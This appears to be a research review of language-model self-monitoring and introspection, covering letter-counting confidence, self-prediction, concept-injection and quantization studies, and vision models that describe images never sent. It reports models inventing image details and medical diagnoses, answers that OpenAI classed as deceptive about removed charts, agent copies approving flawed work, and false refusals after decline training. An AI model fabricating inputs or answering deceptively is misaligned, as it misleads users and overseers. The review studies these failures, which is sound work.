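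Eight models scored at least 15 points on average, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. On six deliberately misleading learning items, 17 of the 20 models answered every item wrong, kept all their answers and bet that they were correct.

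Cacioli says the behaviour of models that keep everything is consistent with monitoring without control, where they may detect errors but do not act on them. They would behave the same way if they detected no errors.

The results also varied greatly between areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.3 points on learning and 93.0 on executive function. But it answered 97.7 percent of the 88 executive function items correctly, which implies only two mistakes, so the higher score depends on whether it withdrew those two answers. Cacioli also reports that more accurate models tended to rank lower on self-monitoring, but the correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal measure was 0.16, which suggests almost no relationship.

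The sixth area tested anticipatory awareness, the ability to foresee a failure. For each question, the model first chose whether to attempt it for full credit, request a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 98.6 percent of questions directly. Cacioli interprets this as a sign that the model monitors its errors but doesn't regulate its behaviour in advance. But the model earned 91 percent of the available credit, so attempting nearly everything was a good strategy. A fairer test would use questions that the model fails about half the time.

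### Confidence about letters

A limited search found no study that measures models' confidence specifically on character-level tasks such as spelling and counting letters. This is the most direct measurement still missing, and the coding and trivia results are a poor substitute. Models can lower their confidence when code looks difficult, as difficult code often does, but a question about the letters in a short word looks easy and is easy for the people who wrote most of the training text. Models' confidence could therefore be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones for letters than for code.

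The small models in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* would be informative to test first. When asked how many times a letter occurred in a word, some almost always answered "1", so nearly all their correct answers were for letters that occurred once. If such a model gave lower confidence when a letter was repeated, its confidence would reflect information about the letters that its answers did not use.

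Overconfidence in letter counting would not by itself show that tokenization caused it. In people, confidence usually falls less than accuracy as a task gets harder, so almost any hard task can produce overconfidence. Researchers would need to compare letter counting with a task that the same model fails equally often but whose input leaves out nothing the model needs, such as arithmetic with the digits separated. If a model got half the items right on both tasks but stated 90 percent confidence on letters and 60 percent on arithmetic, difficulty could not explain the difference.

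## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A model that lowers its confidence on a hard question may be judging the question rather than itself. Long multiplications are hard for almost everyone, and a model can learn this from text. Similarly, a chatbot that says it sees tokens rather than letters may be repeating an article about another model. Researchers therefore compare how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour. If a second model with the same public information does just as well, the first has shown no special knowledge of itself.

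### Facts a model has read about models

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model may give it only because its developers trained it to. A model may likewise say "I see tokens, not letters" only because of its training. A byte-level model trained on the same text might say this too, even though it would be false.

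General facts about tokens are also a poor guide to how any particular word is split. Roberts and colleagues discuss the common rule that a token is about four characters long. By that rule, the 28 letters of "antidisestablishmentarianism" would make seven tokens, but Claude's tokenizer splits the word into nine, and Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

Some self-knowledge lies between a memorised fact and the detection of a particular error. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code. The model could then state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe itself. The statement correctly describes a habit, but it doesn't show that the model can tell which of its programs are insecure. Similarly, a model could know that it often miscounts letters. To detect a difficulty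 with a particular word, it would have to respond differently to words it is about to miscount than to words it is about to count correctly.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same public information would lack. A fact about a model passes if the model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data, does not. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" fails if the model has seen many of its own answers marked wrong, because another model could draw the same conclusion from those marks.

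Their experiments asked models about hypothetical behaviour. Suppose a model completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If the researchers ask it in a separate conversation what the second character of its answer would be, the correct reply is "u". They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples about Llama's behaviour. They then tested both on prompt sets that neither had seen in training, and repeated the experiment with the roles swapped.

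| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model did better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the training. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time.

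However, the advantage was limited. Before the special training, models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not predict the length of their own responses. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent. That result matters here because the models that miscounted letters in "strawberry" often confirmed the mistake when users asked if they were sure.

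Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behavior by simulation, first computing the answer it would give and then extracting the property it was asked about, such as the answer's second character. If so, self-prediction would not help the model detect a miscount. Asked how many r's it would count in "strawberry", the model would run the same faulty process and correctly predict that it would say "two", without detecting that the answer is wrong.

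### An outsider that is nearly identical

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so each may be a poor judge of the other for reasons unrelated to privileged access. For example, a model's answers about itself might have a correlation of 0.20 with its own behaviour and 0.10 with the behaviour of an unrelated model. This difference is not evidence of special self-knowledge if the answers also have a correlation of 0.20 with the behaviour of a near-copy of the model.

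Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed their study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, around this problem. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The first experiment used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model's direct preference for sentence *A* over sentence *B* is log P(*A*) − log P(*B*), where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Its stated preference comes from its answers to questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

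The models judged grammar well by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did. But once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected, and in some comparisons slightly worse. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

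The regression behind this result is open to question because a model's similarity to itself is always exactly 1, at the edge of the data. The comparison between near-copies avoids this problem and showed no significant advantage for the model itself. But only the OLMo models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had such copies, and with correlations this low, a small advantage would be hard to detect.

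Song and colleagues suggest that Binder's positive result may have come from the special training or from uncontrolled differences between the models. Lindsey accepts that models have privileged access to what they have learned, but sees no evidence in either study that they examine their own processing. The newer *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive, reporting that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they choose outputs, though this ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

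Song's study is the closest of these to the question about letters, since it concerns a model's knowledge of language. It does not answer that question, though, because tokenization does not hide the words of a sentence or their order. A model could lack access to its grammatical knowledge and still have some sign that its spelling of a word is unreliable.

### Questions on which models disagree

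Another test is whether a model's own activations predict its errors better than another model's do. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Each probe used activations from either that model or a different one reading the same question. The three main models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

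On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations gave no general advantage. Outside probes did as well for all three models in mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions. But the models mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80 percent of the factual ones and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. If two models agree on 80 of 100 questions, a probe that perfectly predicts one model's success will be right about the other 80 times, without any information specific to the other model.

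Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5 percent. They still had no advantage in mathematics. The researchers think this is because a model has to retrieve a fact from its own memory, and its activations show how well the retrieval is going. The factual advantage began in the early to middle layers and grew in later layers.

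Part of the 5 percent may arise because the outsider's probe picks up signs that the outsider itself will succeed, which would mislead the probe on exactly these questions. But that would also mean that some activations contain information specific to one model.

Letter counting resembles both kinds of task. A model has to recall a token's spelling, which it learned in training, and then count the letters. If the pattern holds, its activations might contain a private signal about the recall but none about the counting. Even then, finding this signal with a probe would not show that the model can report it.

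### Noticing a planted concept

A model can pass many tests of self-report by working out the right answer from the input alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two studies in which models had learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well as the models.

Lindsey avoided this problem by changing a model's activations while leaving the text the same. To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded Claude's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In a different prompt, he told Claude that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. While Claude read this prompt, he added this difference to its activations at one layer. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection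 before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The commercial Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A report of an injected thought was therefore informative, although Claude missed most injections.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a much larger replication, with 821 concepts, that measured noticing an injection separately from naming the injected concept. The rates in the table exclude incoherent responses and come from the best layer for each measure.

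| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. Some reports of injections also reflect a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. In one setting, Qwen with an injected concept said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that in the same setting, so this tendency does not fully explain those reports.

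Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection into their activations from an ordinary but odd prompt. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classed these trials as injections too. The models still could not reliably separate the two when the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer. The researchers could not test Claude this way because only Anthropic has access to its activations.

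Both criticisms are compatible with a limited kind of self-monitoring. A detector that responds to anything unusual could still be useful when a model is about to make a mistake, provided the mistake involves something unusual.

### Noticing that something is missing

Tokenization adds nothing strange to a model's activations, so an experiment that removes something would be a better comparison. The closest so far is in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026). Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. For example, dropping half of the values 2, −1, 4 and 3 might leave 4, 0, 0 and 6.

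The researchers applied dropout to one of two sentences and asked eight open models which one had been perturbed. With strong enough dropout, all eight answered correctly at least about 80 percent of the time, and most reached 100 percent. The models also had some success when shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. They answered yes at most 12.6 percent of the time when the sentence was intact, while most answered yes at least 66 percent of the time at the strongest dropout that still let them answer simple questions.

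These models detected a loss that was also a departure from how they normally process a sentence, whereas processing subword tokens is normal for them. A model that has never received the letters of "berry" has no usual state in which they are present, so a detector of unusual activations would have nothing to react to. Discovery theory includes a similar point about patients who have lost sensation in a limb.

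Locating a disturbance may also require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one had been changed, so chance was 11.1 percent. Early in training, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. But the probe reached 37.2 percent even in the untrained network, with random weights. Evidence of the change spreads through the network by itself, and the model only has to learn to report it.

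A model might still detect indirectly that it has trouble with a word. Its recall of a rare token's spelling could be weak or inconsistent, as with the half-remembered facts in the study by Ashuach and colleagues. The model would be detecting poor recall rather than the absence of letters from its input, but that would be enough to lower its confidence in its letter count.

### What models know about their own tokens

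Few studies have asked models directly about their tokens. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a category called "token awareness", but its tasks concern units such as words in a sentence, not the pieces into which a model's own tokenizer cuts the text. In *Can I understand what I create?* (2024), GPT-4 scored 0.03 out of 1 and GPT-3.5 scored zero at counting the words in paragraphs they had written. Both models are old, and this test also used words rather than tokens.

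The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 collection of tests of what models know about themselves, includes a task called Predict Tokens that comes closer to testing whether a model knows its own tokenization. Binder and colleagues report that models improved on this task after being trained to predict their own behaviour, but did not improve consistently on the dataset's other tasks. Predict Tokens concerns the tokens a model would write, so a good score would not show that the model knows how its tokenizer has split a word in the question.

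In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) asked six models how many tokens they had just used to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-stacking puzzle. The researchers were studying "context anxiety", in which a model wrongly predicts that a task will exceed its token limit. The models' estimates were about 24 percent too high when they showed this anxiety and 19 percent too low when they did not.

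Those errors are averages, which can hide large individual errors. One estimate that is 50 percent too high and another that is 50 percent too low average out to zero. The puzzle also makes estimation easy, even for a system that cannot inspect its tokenizer, because *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Anyone who knew the number of disks and the typical length of a written move could make a reasonable guess, and the study did not compare the models with such an outsider.

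A stricter test of whether a model knows how its input is tokenized would use strings of equal length that the tokenizer splits into different numbers of tokens. The model would have to give the correct token count more often than an outsider who knew only the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters long.

### Whether this is introspection at all

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that even accurate reports by a language model would not be introspection. Her first reason is that introspection needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a model only creates the appearance of one. She compares the model's self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which can be detailed even though no one had the experiences it describes.

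Her second reason is that a person who introspects can't be mistaken about whose mental state it is. If you notice a pain, you don't need to check that it is yours. She argues that a model's judgements about itself rest on public text that could equally support a judgement about another system. Her third reason is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so self-monitoring alone is not enough for introspection.

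The opposing view defines introspection by what it does. Zakharova quotes the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, for whom a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) takes a similar position. Lindsey quotes their definition, which counts a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Neither definition requires consciousness or a lasting self.

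Comsa and Shanahan tested a model's self-knowledge by asking it to estimate its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Zakharova replies that the model could have inferred the setting from the text it had just written, as any reader could. Lindsey would not count such an inference as introspection either, because he requires the information to reach the model's self-report through its internal processing.

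Experiments can therefore settle part of the second objection. In the injection studies, the text did not indicate which trials contained an injection, so the models' reports cannot have rested on public information alone. The third objection is harder to test. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large. The rule would be reliable, but few people would call it introspection. A survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*, found no consensus on how to define or measure metacognitive abilities in language models.

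Zakharova's first objection does not depend on how well a model performs, so it would apply even to a model that flagged every word it was about to miscount. The objection would be a reason not to call the flags introspection, but not a reason to ignore them.

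## Models with missing images and models with degraded weights

To show that a model is unaware of a deficit, a researcher first has to establish that the deficit exists. This is hard with letter counting, because a model may have learned much of a word's spelling even though it receives tokens rather than letters. Some researchers avoid the problem by creating the deficit themselves. They leave out an image that a question refers to, or store the model's weights less precisely, and then compare the model's reports with the change they made.

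### Images that nobody sent

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models questions about images without attaching any. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and both listed visible features that supported their answers. Gemini-3-Pro estimated that a crowd had 98 people.

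A mirage is a confident description of an image that the model never received. On a test of 200 questions in 20 categories, the models produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the automatic judge counted any answer as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so even a bare "yes" would count. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found similar rates of 57 to 75 percent in 14 models on a test that included blank and unrelated images.

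The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models produced mirages. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced them 90 to 100 percent of the time. Models noticed missing images more often in chat apps than through the interfaces that programmers use, but adding a false statement that the message had one attachment eliminated this advantage.

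The researchers used the same false line when they asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. The model reported a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings. This shows what the model invents in response to a misleading prompt, but it doesn't show how often the model would invent findings after a failed upload.

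### Right answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks, and four models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. This measure does not correct for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70 percent with images could score 50 percent by guessing at random, which is 71 percent of its usual accuracy.

Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests for which the paper gives enough detail to compare the models' accuracy with chance. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without images, then with them.

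| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8 / 61.5% | 44.9 / 63.5% | 32.1 / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9 / 65.5% | 49.2 / 65.9% | 37.9 / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 47.9 / 76.0% | 49.6 / 68.0% | 44.6 / 81.0% |

All the models did better than chance without images, so the text of the questions reveals a lot about the answers. But Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47 to 55 percent of its accuracy on these tests without images. The paper also states that models' scores without images were always higher than the gain from adding images, but these numbers contradict that for Gemini-3-Pro on the first two benchmarks.

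The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. A model that answers this well without images makes few errors from which it could detect that an image is missing.

### Telling the model that the image is gone

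In a comparison that bears more directly on awareness, Asadi and colleagues retested GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table, again without images. This time they told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the warning in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

The model had the same evidence about each question in both conditions. If it had already been treating the image as missing, telling it so should have made little difference. The drop suggests that it had been working as if an image were there, rather than knowingly guessing without admitting it.

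But the added text also told the model to guess and to write down its reasons, and either instruction could have lowered its accuracy. Giving the same instructions with the image attached would help to show whether they caused the drop. The comparison also covers only one model. If the effect is real, it creates a problem for developers, because training that rewards only correct answers would favour models that ignore the absence of an image.

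A model may detect that an image is missing and still answer without mentioning it. Many of the benchmark prompts told models that they must choose an option. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that such instructions can have a large effect. In a test with the charts removed from questions about them, GPT-5.2 gave an answer that OpenAI classed as deceptive 88.8 percent of the time when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54 percent of the time when it did not. GPT-5.1's rate was about 34 percent in both cases. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following instructions more strictly. A model that may output only an integer cannot mention a missing chart, but that restriction does not explain the 54 percent rate without a strict format.

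Training can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 87 percent for the older model o3 on a similar test and 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete tasks with missing inputs, including images. The higher rates for GPT-5's successors suggest that the improvement did not last, although the tests may not have been identical.

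### Probes for mirages

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They reworded each question four times and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image a mirage if it was nearly identical to the one given without it, assuming that the model had ignored the image. They labelled it genuine if the model had said without the image that it could not answer.

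The researchers then trained linear probes to distinguish the two kinds of answer, using activations recorded with the image present. Probes trained on matched pairs of answers to the same question were right 57 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They beat a classifier given only the text by 1 to 13 percentage points.

Another probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and reached 97 percent on radiology questions. That result is partly built into the method, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

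These probes predict, using an indirect label, whether a model relied on an image that was present. They do not show that a model registers the absence of an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that models sometimes answer from the question's wording alone and sometimes construct something like a false image internally. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on radiology questions, whose wording reveals little about the answer.

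The effect of rewording may be more informative about awareness. For some questions, a light paraphrase changed whether the model acknowledged the missing image. Unless this was random variation between answers, whatever the model detects about its input does not reliably affect what it reports.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that mirages follow from ordinary training. Every training question about an image comes with the right image, so the model is never penalised for responding badly to a missing or wrong one. Training may also do little to discourage the model from ignoring images altogether.

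Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. H(*A* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. The best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, by this amount:

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the image loses 1 bit of information per question if both answers are equally common, 0.47 bits if the wording already makes "yes" 90 percent likely, and 0.08 bits if the wording makes it 99 percent likely.

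The researchers trained models on four versions of each question: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), and an image from another field. The models had to answer the first version and decline the others. In an earlier training stage, they had learned to match questions with their images.

Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of invalid images that models treated as valid fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. Ahmed and colleagues call these responses mirages too. The table gives averages over their four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

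| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False refusals with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusals are the main drawback, ranging from 3.5 to 25 percent across the four runs. One run on another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9 percent but made the model refuse 44.3 percent of questions with the right image. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 52.9 percent before training to 35.9 percent after.

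A model that refused every question would produce no mirages, so a low mirage rate does not by itself show that a model detects missing images better. When the researchers adjusted two of the Qwen runs to refuse valid questions equally often, the gap between their mirage rates shrank from 8.1 points to at most 2.7. The runs differed mostly in how readily the model refused, not in how well it told valid images from invalid ones.

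The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages after training on different kinds of example.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Image from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
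| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |

Training the model only on correct images made mirages almost universal, which supports the researchers' explanation. Adding black images taught the model to decline only black images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions in general did not solve the problem either.

The training carried over to new subject matter. Leaving one of ten subject areas out of training hardly changed the mirage rate in that area, and the rate on a separate benchmark fell from 38 to 5.2 percent. So the model learned something more general than particular pictures, but its training mostly had to include each kind of invalid image. The rates are probably too high, because human reviewers confirmed only about 60 percent of the mirages the automatic judge identified.

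An outside check can achieve much the same result without self-monitoring. Miah used a separate model to measure how well each question matched its image and withheld answers when the match was poor, which reduced mirages to 7.5 percent.

### How far the comparison with Anton syndrome holds

When doctors showed scissors to a blind man with Anton syndrome, he reported a white coat. His answer was much like a mirage because it was specific, confident and unrelated to what was in front of him.

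But unlike the patient, who has lost his sight, a model without an image can still describe the image if somebody attaches it. It is more like a person who receives a letter asking about an enclosed photograph and finds none. The question also implies that there is an image, and the required format may not let the model say otherwise. The best evidence against a close match is that GPT-5.1 behaved differently after being told that the image was gone, while patients with Anton syndrome may keep claiming to see after doctors correct them. Researchers could test the comparison more directly by asking a model whether its input contains an image, both before and after it describes one.

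A black image resembles blindness more closely, because the model receives visual input with nothing in it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted black images about three times as often as images from another field. An empty image may conflict with the question less obviously than a wrong one, which would fit David Levine's discovery theory. However, the scoring also gave models credit for correctly describing a wrong image, which they could not do with a black one.

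### Lowering the precision of the weights

Quantization degrades the model itself by storing its weights at lower numerical precision, usually to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16. In the simplest method, a group of weights shares a step size, and the computer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of it. With a step size of 0.1, the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04 become 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.

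In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) used quantization as an artificial injury. They made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four open models to compare with the 16-bit originals. One method, round-to-nearest (RTN), only rounds the weights, while the other two, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to limit the damage. The table shows how 4-bit quantization changed each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark.

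| Model | 16-bit score | GPTQ | AWQ | RTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −43.3 |

The 8-bit copies stayed within half a point of the originals, except for Gemma with AWQ, which lost 18.8 points. This weakens the comparison with anosognosia, because most of the 8-bit copies had hardly any deficit to detect. A copy that cannot report that its weights are 8-bit lacks a technical fact about itself, much like a person who does not know their blood type.

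### Asking models about their own precision

Izawa and colleagues asked each model whether anything had modified it, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They used 240 versions of each question and turned off reasoning. Even the original models often answered wrongly, so the important comparison is between their answers and those of the copies.

The 8-bit copies answered much like the originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The answers also varied greatly between quantization methods. The researchers think the changes reflect a general loss of performance rather than awareness of it.

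Next, they showed each model an answer it had written to an ordinary question and asked again about its weights. This procedure, based on video replay for stroke patients, did not help the models. The patient FG could see on video that his leg did not move, but a fluent paragraph from a slightly degraded model contains no such obvious failure.

Linear probes confirmed that the answers contain very little information about the precision of the model that wrote them. The researchers had each original model read answers written at all three precisions, and trained a probe on its activations to identify which precision each answer came from. The probe was right less than 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

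The results were very different when all three versions of a model received the same prompts and the probe used each version's own activations. The probe could not identify a version's precision from the embeddings, which were not quantized. After the first quantized layer, it identified the precision almost perfectly, and its accuracy stayed above 80 percent through the later layers.

The models' activations therefore contain a clear trace of quantization that their self-reports do not reflect. This supports the disconnection theory of anosognosia only if the trace contains information about impairment, and it may not. The probe learned to recognise three particular sets of weights. Because changing the weights shifts the activations consistently, it could do this even if all three sets worked equally well.

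### Teaching models to report their precision

Izawa and colleagues then tried to train the missing ability, first by training the original models to judge written answers. With a single answer, the models identified its precision 35 to 39 percent of the time. With one answer from each precision, they picked out the answer from the requested precision 61 to 63 percent of the time. Most of this success came from recognising the 4-bit answer, since a judge that always recognised it and guessed between the other two would score 67 percent. The judges were undamaged, so this experiment measures how well precision can be identified from text, not self-awareness.

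Training on internal signals worked much better. The researchers attached the same adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model. They gave all three versions identical prompts and trained the adapter so that each version would output its own precision. Accuracy passed 90 percent within about 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 percent, even on wordings not in the training data. With three identical 16-bit models, accuracy never rose above chance, so the adapter must have used internal differences between the versions.

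But the adapter had not learned to detect quantization in general. After training on GPTQ, it identified 8-bit copies made with AWQ or RTN as 16-bit. Accuracy also fell sharply on GPTQ copies in which a different number of weights shared a step size. Training on GPTQ and AWQ together did not make it work on other methods.

The trained models also answered related questions inconsistently. When the researchers asked whether the weights were quantized, the 8-bit and 4-bit copies answered yes more often than before training, but so did the 16-bit originals. A model could therefore correctly identify its weights as 16-bit and still answer that they were quantized.

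This is a serious problem for teaching self-monitoring with labels. The training rewarded the adapter for matching three internal patterns with three answers, but nothing connected the answer "4-bit" with making more mistakes. The labels "apple", "pear" and "plum" would probably have worked as well. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar limit when training on black images did not help with wrong images.

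A more convincing test would use a kind of damage that was absent from training and ask the model about the damage's effects. RTN at 4 bits reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1 to 25.8. If the quantized copy still predicted getting about 69 percent of the questions right, its belief about its ability would be out of date, much as the belief of a patient with anosognosia is. Izawa and colleagues asked the models about their weights, not about their chances of success.

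The researchers suggest teaching a model what its activations normally look like, so that it can report departures from that pattern. They also suggest letting it reason before it answers. Teaching the normal pattern might generalise better than teaching a separate label for each method, but it requires a reliable record of the model's undamaged state, much as the comparator in theories of anosognosia requires a prediction.

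### Noticing a fault and approving the work

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) applies a different clinical term, anosodiaphoria (lack of concern about a known deficit), to groups of models.

The study used four long documents with 16 contradictions between distant sections. In one contract, for example, a clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent termination disputes to a court in Tokyo. When a single model read the whole document, nine of the ten systems missed 21 to 38 percent of the contradictions. When five copies of a model reviewed separate sections and combined their findings, the same systems missed 74 to 100 percent.

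The section assignments did not match the structure of the documents, which could have confused the models. Fukui therefore corrected the assignments for two documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7. Detection still fell from 87.5 percent with one model to 15 percent with five.

Much of this loss is unsurprising, because a model that sees only one clause cannot detect that another contradicts it. The models also had no indication that the document had been divided, just as a model that receives tokens may have no indication of what the tokens leave out.

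The claim about anosodiaphoria rests on a few transcripts. In one, several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in private notes that the contract's clauses all favoured the same party. Their final report identified none of the four contradictions and approved the work. Fukui argues that the models perceived the fault but did not treat it as important.

That interpretation is doubtful. A contract can favour one party without contradicting itself, so the notes do not show that the models had found the contradictions. The observation might also have been lost when the models combined their findings, which would be closer to disconnection than to indifference. The study also does not show how common the behaviour is, because the automatic judges used to identify it were too unreliable. Finally, anosodiaphoria concerns a patient's own deficit, whereas the fault here was in the contract.

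The study also found a trade-off like the one between mirages and false refusals. Newer Claude models working in groups generally missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms about documents without any. Fukui found that their ability to tell the two kinds of document apart did not improve steadily, and concluded that the newer models mainly needed less evidence before reporting a problem.

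### What this can show about a tokenizer

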